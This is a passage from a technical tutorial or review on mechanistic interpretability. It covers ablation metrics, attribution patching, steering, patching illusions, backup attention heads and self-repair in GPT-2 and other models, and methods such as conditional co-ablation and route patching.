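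The margin can also fail to detect an effect. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 80%, "John" 10%, and thousands of other tokens 10% in total. Removing a component that supports names in general lowers both names' scores by 2. The margin between them doesn't change, and "Mary" remains the most likely token, but its probability falls to 49% and KL is 0.29. A change of zero in the margin is correct as a measure of whether the component helps to choose between the names, but not as a measure of whether it affects the output at all.

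Another weakness of probability is that it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda looked for heads that suppress the correct name. In their corrupted runs, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower the average by more than that. One head known to suppress the name had an effect of −0.022 on probability, just short of the detection threshold of about −0.027, though it was detected when they measured the margin instead.

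A patch can also increase the margin just by damaging the network. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer is often the likely one, so general damage lowers its score and makes the correct answer look better by comparison. Checking the two answers' scores separately reveals this. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the runs are done.

### Deciding that an effect is small

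No ablation has an effect of exactly zero, so a researcher has to decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible. There is no standard threshold. It could be a fraction of the clean margin, such as 5%, or the largest effect that would leave the research conclusion unchanged. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. This is useful for finding unusual heads, but it doesn't show that the rest are unimportant, because a few very large effects can increase the standard deviation enough that moderate ones fall below the threshold.

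A confidence interval shows whether the data are precise enough to call an effect negligible. Suppose the average effect on 100 prompts is 0.05 logits, with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.25. The effect isn't significantly different from zero, but if the threshold is 0.1, this result doesn't show that it is negligible. For that, the whole interval must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which would take about 1,540 prompts with the same average and spread. Prompts built from one template are not independent, so adding more of them gives less precision than this calculation suggests.

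Random components used for comparison need to be similar to the one under test. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether certain heads responded to the removal of three particular heads or to any equally severe damage. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original set in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. A test of whether a component's effect is small should instead use controls that match the component's type, layer and output size, and not match them on damage, because damage is what the test measures.

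A component can also have large effects on individual inputs but a small average effect. If it raises the margin by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero. The average can also be small because the component rarely matters. A head that adds 1 logit on 2% of tokens and nothing elsewhere has an average effect of 0.02. Rushing and Nanda found that attention heads had notable direct effects on only a small share of tokens, so they analysed the top 2% for each head.

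Reporting the spread of effects, or the average of their absolute values, reveals both patterns. Because absolute values are never negative, noise alone makes their average positive. The random controls show how large this average is from noise alone.

A feature's effects can differ between contexts in more than sign. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded the change in every token's score. Few features pushed the scores in one consistent direction. Features involved in copying words or applying rules from the prompt had especially varied effects, as expected if the word to copy changes each time. Measuring only the difference between two fixed tokens' scores would capture little of this variation.

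A result on one set of prompts is also weak evidence about others, so Mueller recommends using varied data and testing on a separate, deliberately different set. To measure effects at later positions, researchers can run the intact and ablated networks on the same continuation and compute the KL divergence between their predictions at every token. They use the same text because if each network generated its own continuation, one different word could change everything after it.

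### Effects that ablation and gradients miss

Ablating a component may leave the output unchanged because several components can each produce that output, or because a backup component takes over. Ablation may also hide a component's role in an intermediate step. Mueller describes a feature in the small model Pythia-70M that promotes the next item in a numbered list. Researchers who had measured effects only on the final output found no earlier features that fed into this feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found a chain of features leading to it. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, features in the next layer detected sequences of numbers, and later ones detected increasing sequences. If a component seems to have no effect on the output, measuring its effect on a later component can show whether anything uses it.

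Running a separate ablation for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the margin changes when an activation changes slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the size of the intended change:

estimated change in margin = (c′ − c) · ∂m/∂c

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every component. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant over the whole change, which can be badly wrong for attention. Suppose a head gives a position 0.001 of its attention. At that point, the position's share rises by only about 0.001 per unit of attention score, so if the score is raised by 10, the gradient estimate of the new share is about 0.011, while the true share is 0.96. *AtP\** (2024) describes many false negatives of this kind, and largely avoids them by recalculating the attention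 weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

Gradients can exaggerate effects as well. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components and found that they were weakly related (R² = 0.27) and that the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to how the downstream network responds, not to the component itself, and adds a second-order term to correct it. Neither the original nor the corrected estimate detects a dormant backup, which has no effect until another component fails. Gradient estimates are suitable for choosing which components to test, but showing that a component has no effect requires intervening on it.

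### What steering adds

Steering tests whether anything downstream can respond to a direction, even when removing the concept changes nothing. For a linear probe with weights w, adding a multiple of w shifts the probe's reading by a chosen amount d:

h′ = h + d · w / ‖w‖²

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* uses this formula on π0.5, a robot-control network. A probe on an early layer predicted how much of a task remained, with R² = 0.95. The researchers shifted the probe's reading by 0.2 to try to make the robot act as if it were further along. Probes on later layers didn't detect the shift, and the robot's actions remained far from those it should have taken later in the task.

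The experiment shows that this direction doesn't control the actions, but it doesn't show that the network ignores progress. The probe's output hardly changed when the researchers named a different object in the instruction, so the probe had probably learned to track the scene rather than progress on the requested task. More generally, a probe's direction may differ from the one that later components use.

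Steering can also fail because it is applied too late in the network. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B-IT to study how the model represents its assistant persona. They left out layer 29 because only five of the model's 34 layers remained after it and steering there had little effect on the text.

Positive results need as much care to interpret. Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted twice each feature's peak activation in their data to make the effects easy to recognise. Such a large change shows what a feature can do, but it is weak evidence of what the feature does at normal strength. Testing several strengths within the natural range gives better evidence.

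### Patching that activates a dormant pathway

Intervening on a single direction can make an unused part of the network appear to affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a toy network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal.

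To patch along a direction v of length 1, one replaces the activation's extent along v with its extent on another input:

h_patched = h + (v · h_other − v · h) v

Suppose the current input is 1, the other input is 5, and v points equally along the first two units. Patching along v changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if v carried the input. This happens because the disconnected first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant second unit. Patching only the first or only the second unit would not change the output.

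Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction in the activations of one MLP so that patching it would make the model switch to the wrong name. They split that direction into a part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero and a part that affects the MLP's output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin and how often the answer switched to the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scored higher than the correct one on average. The last three rows show results for the same test in the residual stream.

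| Patched activation | Reduction in margin | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that the output matrix maps to zero eliminated most of its effect, whereas nearly all of the effect remained in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction mostly worked through a dormant pathway. They consider it possible but implausible that the MLP instead contains two real signals that normally cancel, because similar directions seem to exist in many MLPs.

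Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations usually extend into directions that the next matrix can't read, so the test can reject a correct explanation. Their example is the toy network's third unit, which carries the signal. By their calculation, patching the readable part of that direction moves the output from 1 to 1.8, not to 5.

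That number depends on leaving the readable part at its original length of about 0.45. The patching formula requires scaling it to length 1, which moves the output to 5, so the third unit passes the test. But the misleading direction also passes, because its readable part points the same way. With only one output, the toy network is too simple for this test to tell the two directions apart, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

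Wu and colleagues also treat a switch in 4.2% of answers as finding nothing, and warn that the percentage reduction in the margin can mislead. For example, a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the margin without affecting behaviour. But in GPT-2 small the average margin was about 3.5, so a 47% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits, which is too large to dismiss. Makelov and colleagues point out that three contributions of that size would change the answer. The two groups agree more than their wording suggests, since both conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions.

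Later work treats the problem more broadly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds pathways to real models that do nothing on ordinary test prompts, to test whether a detection method identifies interventions that activate them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) suggests another check, which is to hold attention weights fixed. Patching the whole state then kept 90% of its effect, whereas the unexpected effects of trained directions came largely through changes in attention. If a trained direction works only by redirecting attention, further evidence is needed to show that it is part of the normal computation.

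### A procedure for measuring the effect

1. Choose the inputs, the metric and the largest effect that will count as negligible before running the experiment.
2. Calculate the component's direct effect on the margin.
3. Measure its total effect with at least two kinds of ablation, including mean or resample ablation over inputs on which the concept varies.
4. Patch between matched prompts in both directions, and report KL alongside the margin.
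5. Repeat the measurements on random components of the same type, layer and output size.
6. Check that the whole confidence interval lies within the threshold, and examine individual inputs for large or opposite effects.
7. Repeat the test on a different set of inputs and at later token positions.
8. If the effect is still negligible, steer the concept within its natural range and measure the response of later components as well as the output.
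9. If only a trained direction has an effect, test it on new examples, patch the whole component, and patch the part of the direction that the next matrix can read.

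## Ruling out components that take over after an ablation

In the toy example's network with a backup, removing component A did not change the output, even though A had supplied the whole margin. The best-studied real case is the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between Mary and John.

### The name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to". The answer is the name that occurs only once, so the model can find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Of its 144 attention heads, 26 carry out most of this computation. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others carry this information to the last position, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The three name movers (heads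 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then by head) put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average and copy that name to the output. Of all the heads, they have the largest positive direct effects on the margin of "Mary" over "John".

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names, which kept the information that a name came next but removed which name it was. The average margin fell by only 5% from 3.56, because other heads were now supplying "Mary". The researchers picked out the eight with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John".

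Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero ablation, on prompts where the intact model's margin was 2.57. The table shows how far the margin fell when they removed a group of heads together, and the sum of the falls when they removed the same heads one at a time.

| Heads removed | Fall when removed together | Sum of separate falls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
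| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas for random sets of the same size the two were about equal. The backups contribute 0.30 to the margin while the name movers work and 1.02 once the name movers are removed. About half of the margin remains even after all eleven heads are removed, so other components must also be able to favour "Mary".

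The direct contributions to the margin show where the compensation came from.

| Heads | Intact network | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, but that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, by 1.17. These 133 include two heads that normally lower the score of a copied name, so part of their rise probably comes from those two lowering it less, rather than from heads raising it more. To test whether the backups' response protects the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

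The answer depends on the name "Mary", which is still in the text after the name movers are ablated. Any head that attends to it can copy it to the last position. The ablation therefore tests whether the network needs one particular route for the name, not whether it needs the name itself.

Backups also make it harder to check an explanation of a circuit. An explanation that lists only the name movers predicts the intact model's answers well, but it wrongly predicts that the model will fail without them. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test. Let F(C) be the average margin when only the circuit C is working, and let M be the whole model. For every set of heads K in the circuit, the following difference should be small:

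| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

The circuit passed when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The list of components that can contribute was therefore incomplete, even for this heavily studied circuit.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might come from dropout, a training method that randomly sets activations to zero so that the network learns to cope without them. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

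"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. For each prompt, it replaced the output of one entire layer with that layer's output on other prompts, then recalculated the direct effect of every later layer on the token that the intact model had ranked first. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute much more, while the others hardly changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

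Late MLP layers responded too. In the intact model many of them lower the score of the leading token. When the ablated attention layer had been promoting that token, they lowered it less. To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the later layers:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. But almost all of the compensation for ablating that layer came from MLPs that had stopped lowering the token's score. New support from other attention layers mattered more when the ablation was earlier in the network. A restored score therefore doesn't by itself show that another component has taken over the ablated one's function.

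Replacing a whole attention layer is a large disturbance, and these results come from one model and one type of prompt. They did not show whether removing a single head would produce the same response on ordinary text.

### Repair after the loss of one head

Rushing and Nanda tested this on a million tokens of general training text in Pythia-1B, and on smaller samples in some other models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as

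self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE ≈ Δlogit + DE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score, and DE is the head's direct effect on that score. The approximation holds because an output taken from unrelated text has a direct effect close to zero, so the head loses roughly all of its DE. In the example from the previous section, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2 when ablated, so self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. A value of 0.5 would mean complete repair, and a higher value would mean the score rose. If the value is negative for a head that had been helping, the ablation also disrupted later components.

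In these models, ablating many of the later-layer heads led to partial repair on average. Even for the same head, the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to so much that the correct token scored higher than before the ablation. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted the result of the ablation. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed fraction of the effect, such as 70%, was restored.

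Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that the repair is incomplete. A few components have much larger effects than the rest, so they should still stand out after repair reduces their measured effects. This helps in a search for a circuit's main components, but it is less useful for judging a single component whose measured effect is near zero, especially on a narrow set of prompts, where repair can be almost complete.

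### Repair by normalisation

Some repair happens without any component changing its output. If an ablation shortens the final residual stream, the scale factor S drops to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. When no later component responds, the change in the correct token's score is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term amplifies the existing score. It can be large because the total score is usually much larger than one head's share. This is why a 2% change in scale could offset more than half of a head's effect in the previous section's example.

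Rushing and Nanda suggest that the scale factor S tends to fall because components that favour the same token write in similar directions. Removing one of them shortens the residual stream vector, and a replacement from unrelated text rarely points the same way. They checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. S fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

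Across many layers and models, the researchers estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough, as it covers only each head's top 2% of tokens, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw values were too extreme to average. They also describe it as possibly 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Rescaling multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so it can make a loss look smaller but, apart from constant terms, can't change which token comes first. Researchers can remove this effect by holding S at its value from the intact run. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed throughout GPT-2 small, the eight backups kept about 81% of the growth in their effects, so normalisation does not explain most of their response.

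### Repair by neurons that stop subtracting

Later neurons can also repair a loss by subtracting less. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, the other 0.7 has been repaired, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

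Rushing and Nanda found that many neurons in the final MLP layers of several models can compensate for an ablated attention head. A few neurons could provide much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But different neurons compensated on different prompts, so a researcher could not prevent the compensation by disabling a fixed set. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

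### Separating the sources of repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair on the Mary and John task into parts that add up exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost from the ablated heads, and H is the fall in the margin at the output. R is the change in the heads that suppress copied names, B is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to copying the correct name caused 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from B and 0.32 from R, which leaves about 0.14 for N.

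They also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, estimating how much each repairs when the ablated heads lose 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, so its margin was slightly higher than before the ablation. The 12-billion-parameter model repaired about 0.12, so about 0.38 of the loss reached the output. The OPT models showed a similar trend.

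On this task, a near-zero total effect is weaker evidence in a small model than in a large one. But B is a net figure, and individual heads in the larger models still helped preserve the answer. The comparison covers only one task and models of up to 12 billion parameters, so it doesn't justify skipping the check in a larger model.

### Two kinds of redundant cause

Philosophers call the backup pattern preemption, as when Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's rock can. Mueller distinguishes this from overdetermination, in which both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have shattered the bottle.

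Saturation could cause overdetermination in a network. Suppose a later neuron's output can't rise above 1, and components A and B can each push it to 1 alone. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both drops it to 0. Recording the other components after an ablation would not reveal this redundancy, because B does the same thing whether or not A is working. It would reveal preemption, in which B's output changes when A is removed.

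Mueller argues that in preemption, ordinary ablation finds the active cause and misses only the backup. This is true if the backup only partly restores the output. If it restored the output completely, the active component would have no total effect either, and the researcher would have to find it another way, for example from its direct effect. The three name movers are close to this case, since removing them reduces the margin by only 11%, although their direct contribution is almost as large as the whole margin.

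Testing every combination of components would find both kinds of redundancy, but there are too many to test. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven. Mueller suggests building up a set one component at a time, at each step adding whichever has the most effect. Another suggestion is to activate components on inputs where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active. In the saturation example, switching on A alone takes the neuron from 0 to 1, which reveals an effect that single ablations miss.

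Preemption is a better-documented problem than simultaneous overdetermination. In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown the latter in a large language model. Components that help produce the same output usually add to each other's effects, so removing one measurably changes the output.

### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues developed, searches for preempted components by asking which ones become more important after a particular set has been removed. The analyst supplies this primary set, S. The method then measures the effect of each remaining component u twice, once in the intact network and once with S removed:

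δ(u) = z − z(without u)

δ(u | S) = z(without S) − z(without S and u)

Here z is the list of scores for every token in the vocabulary. To turn each list of changes into one number, the method takes its variance, weighting each token by its probability p in the intact network:

E(δ) = Σ p(t) · (δ(t) − δ̄)²

The mean change δ̄ uses the same weights. Subtracting it matters because raising every score equally leaves the probabilities as they were. After averaging over prompts, the final score is

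growth(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

A component scores zero if it is equally important in both states or irrelevant in both. A backup scores high because its effect grows. Scoring the 141 heads outside the primary set on the Mary and John task takes 284 runs per prompt, two for each head plus two reference runs.

The second state is necessary because a perfect backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact network. Gong and colleagues prove this with an example, which can be simplified to one margin:

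margin = q + (1 − q) · b

Here q is 1 when the primary component works and 0 when it doesn't, and b is the backup's activation. The activation of an irrelevant component, n, does not appear in the formula. Suppose b and n are both 1. While q is 1, the margin is 1 whatever b is, so ablating b or n doesn't change it, and the gradient for each is zero. Any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network must therefore be the same for both. Removing the primary component sets q to 0, which makes the margin equal to b. Ablating b then lowers the margin from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

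A second result says what the change in a component's effect consists of. With one primary component A and one candidate B, it is

δ(B | A) − δ(B) = δ(A and B) − δ(A) − δ(B)

This is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each alone. In the first section's backed-up network, the result is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. With a larger primary set, the change also includes every interaction between the candidate and two or more members of the set. The method captures their combined effect without measuring each combination separately.

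### How well the method recovers known backups

Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers as the primary set and checked how highly the method ranked the eight known backups. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact network | 0.603 |
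| AtP*, a gradient-based estimate, in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the AtP* estimate | 0.938 |

The improvement comes mostly from comparing the two states, since the same subtraction works almost as well with gradients. The result also depends on removing the right heads. When the researchers used the 16 matched wrong sets described in the previous section, the average fell to about 0.40.

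The comparison with 0.665 covers only scores that estimate a component's effect on the output, the kind of information the proof is about. Other measurements of the intact network did much better. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the correct name gave 0.96. A researcher who already knows what the primary heads do can therefore find likely backups before ablating anything, though only an intervention can show that they take over.

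The test is also partly circular. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads with large direct effects, which favors a method that also removes the name movers. Gong and colleagues addressed this by using only the intact network to choose five likely backups, which were heads that attend to the correct name and tend to copy names but have little direct effect. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

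A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still include heads other than backups near the top. Four of the eight known backups were in the method's top eight, and about six were in its top 20. The other four heads in the top eight may also take part in the repair, since the original list was not meant to be exhaustive. After the name movers were removed, holding the method's top eight at their intact outputs lowered the margin by 0.90. The drop was 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the latter varied widely between sets.

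### Results on other circuits and models

Nobody has a list of known backups for other models, so Gong and colleagues had to use less direct tests. In one, they removed four groups of heads, one group at a time, including the name movers and heads that continue repeated sequences. They then held each remaining head at its intact output and measured the extra damage, which shows how much that head had been repairing. Growth scores agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. The method can suggest which heads to test, but its ranking poorly predicts how much each one repairs.

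The other test used eight models from 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers took four heads that continue repeated sequences as the primary set and used several methods to choose ten more to remove. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models, by a factor of 6.7 on average across model families. The heads chosen by AtP* in the intact network had a slightly higher average factor, 6.9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a factor of about 22 for both methods, which raised both averages considerably.

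This test can't easily distinguish backups from components that are important anyway, because removing either kind does damage. It shows that the method selects important heads in other models, but the evidence that it is especially good at finding backups comes almost entirely from GPT-2 small.

The method's main practical limit is that it needs a primary set. An incomplete set mattered little, since supplying just one of the three name movers still gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads did more harm, and with four of them in the set the ROC-AUC fell to 0.74. A researcher who has just ablated a component and seen no effect can use that component as a candidate primary set. It is a good choice if it has a large direct effect or is known to carry the concept. The method cannot be used if neither the active component nor its backup is known.

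### What a dormant backup does in the intact network

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent backups respond to the strength of an earlier signal all the time, rather than lying dormant and switching on only after a failure. On their account, an ablation is just an unusually large change in that signal.

They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the margin. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers varied their activations in steps between the normal value and the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step they measured how much a later unit, r, contributed to the margin, and fitted a straight line:

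E(λ) = own + γλ

The signal strength λ is 1 in the intact network, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when the neuron has its value from the opposite statement. A unit with a negative slope γ contributes more as the signal weakens. If a unit responded only to a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between reasonably well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

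On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they turned the name movers down in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and finally 15%, with no sign of a threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues present this as a single explanation of self-repair, which goes further than their evidence. They chose the 81 units because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion that follow the rule may differ among other units. The straight line also holds only within the signal's natural range, and zero ablation can push the signal outside it. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, which is normalisation's share of the ablated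 head's direct effect, not of later units' responses.

The eight backups in GPT-2 small are active in the intact network. They add 0.57 to the margin directly, and removing them lowers it by 0.30. Rushing and Nanda also observed that the backups are sometimes the heads that move names in ordinary text. The backups began moving names on the original task as well when the researchers gave them the input that the name movers normally receive. One possible explanation is that both groups respond to a signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers, which mostly come earlier, remove the signal once they have supplied one. Not every function seems to work this way. In an informal observation, other components did not appear to compensate for the loss of heads that look back at the previous token.

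By contrast, the intact network's output does not depend at all on a perfect backup like the one in the proof on the inputs tested, even if a probe can read the concept from the backup's activation. The network does not use the backup on those inputs, but the backup can still affect the output.

Rushing and Nanda ask whether an ablated component would be irrelevant if the network repaired its loss perfectly, or important but compensated for. The answer depends on the researcher's goal. The name movers should get most of the credit in an explanation of how the intact network produced "Mary", because they supply most of the margin in that run. Removing them will not be enough to stop the network from producing "Mary", so someone with that goal needs to know what happens without them.

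## Information that nothing downstream reads

If ablating a concept does not change the output and no other component has compensated for the ablation, nothing downstream may be reading the concept, as in case (a) of the toy example. A single null result rarely establishes this, because information can leave a token's position by several routes and most experiments cover only one.

### How information can stay unread

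A later component reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. If d is a concept's direction and the stream extends a distance s along it, the component receives

W(h + s·d) = Wh + s·Wd

If a component reads the residual stream through a matrix W, and Wd = 0 for some direction d, then changing the stream along d does not change the component's input. Attention heads ignore many directions. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and each matrix that a head uses to read it keeps only 64. MLPs and the output matrix are much less selective, so it is unlikely that every later component ignores a direction completely. In practice, calling a direction "unread" usually means that its effect is negligible.

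Information can also be stuck at its token's position. A language model predicts the next token from the last position, so information from earlier positions can reach it only through attention. The receiving position computes a query, and each position it can attend to supplies a key and a value. The match between query and key determines how much of the value the receiving position takes in. A concept that affects neither the keys nor the values stays where it is, however much attention its position gets. Attention in each layer reads the state that enters that layer, so whatever the last layer writes at an earlier position cannot affect the last position.

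A probe can find a concept that no component computed. Suppose two features each have their own direction. Let a be 1 when the first feature is present and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the second. A linear probe can then detect that both features are present, because a + b exceeds 1.5 only in that case. But no threshold on a weighted sum of a and b can detect that exactly one is present. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* discusses evidence that language models represent "exactly one" combinations too, and suggests that they may do so "by accident", as a by-product of some other useful computation. Later components may still read a by-product, so its origin doesn't settle whether the network uses it.

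### Testing one route at a time

Researchers can test which of these explanations applies by intervening on a route, meaning everything that one position takes in from another through attention. They can block the route by setting the attention between the two positions to zero, or patch it by giving the receiving position the keys and values from a run on a different prompt (the donor) while leaving the rest of the network alone.

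If blocking a route has no effect, the output doesn't depend on anything that travels along it, unless another route supplies the same information. If blocking does have an effect, patching in activations from a donor prompt can show what the route carries. The researcher chooses donors that differ from the original prompt in one respect at a time and checks which differences show up in the answer. If the answer follows the donor when one feature changes but not when another does, the route isn't delivering a quantity that depends on both.

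A route patch replaces everything the receiving position gets from the source, so it doesn't rely on a probe having found the right direction. For the same reason, it is less likely to activate a dormant pathway than a patch along a single trained direction.

### The base-digit experiment

The digit task of Darade and Thorat suits this test because the correct answer has an explicit formula:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

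The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, N / B^D is 500 / 49, or about 10.2. This rounds down to 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. This matches the third digit from the right in 1313, which is 500 written in base 7.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data. The researchers then trained linear probes for each step of the formula. The table shows where each probe worked best, and how well a regression on the raw values of N, B and D did without the network.

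| Quantity | Best position and layer | R² of probe | R² from raw N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D's digit, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | D's digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | D's digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | First answer digit, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The order suggests that the network works through the formula step by step, computing the quotient at the position of D's digit and sending it to the output. But probes could already read much of this information from the untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as from the trained ones. At D's digit, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained network's score for the quotient and a perfect score.

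The output positions need something from D's digit, because accuracy fell to 32% when Darade and Thorat blocked the route between them in every layer. Accuracy stayed at 91% when they blocked only layers 2 to 9 but fell to 35% when they also blocked layer 1, so the most important information leaves early. Because the quotient was already decodable in the early layers, blocking could not show whether the output positions were taking in the quotient or just D.

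Patching could test whether anything downstream reads the information. The table gives an example of each kind of donor for the prompt above, whose answer is 3, and the average results over the three networks.

| Example donor | Donor's answer | Answers unchanged | Answers matching the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 600, B = 7, D = 2 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| N = 500, B = 9, D = 2 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| N = 500, B = 7, D = 1 | 1 | 0% | 99.84% |

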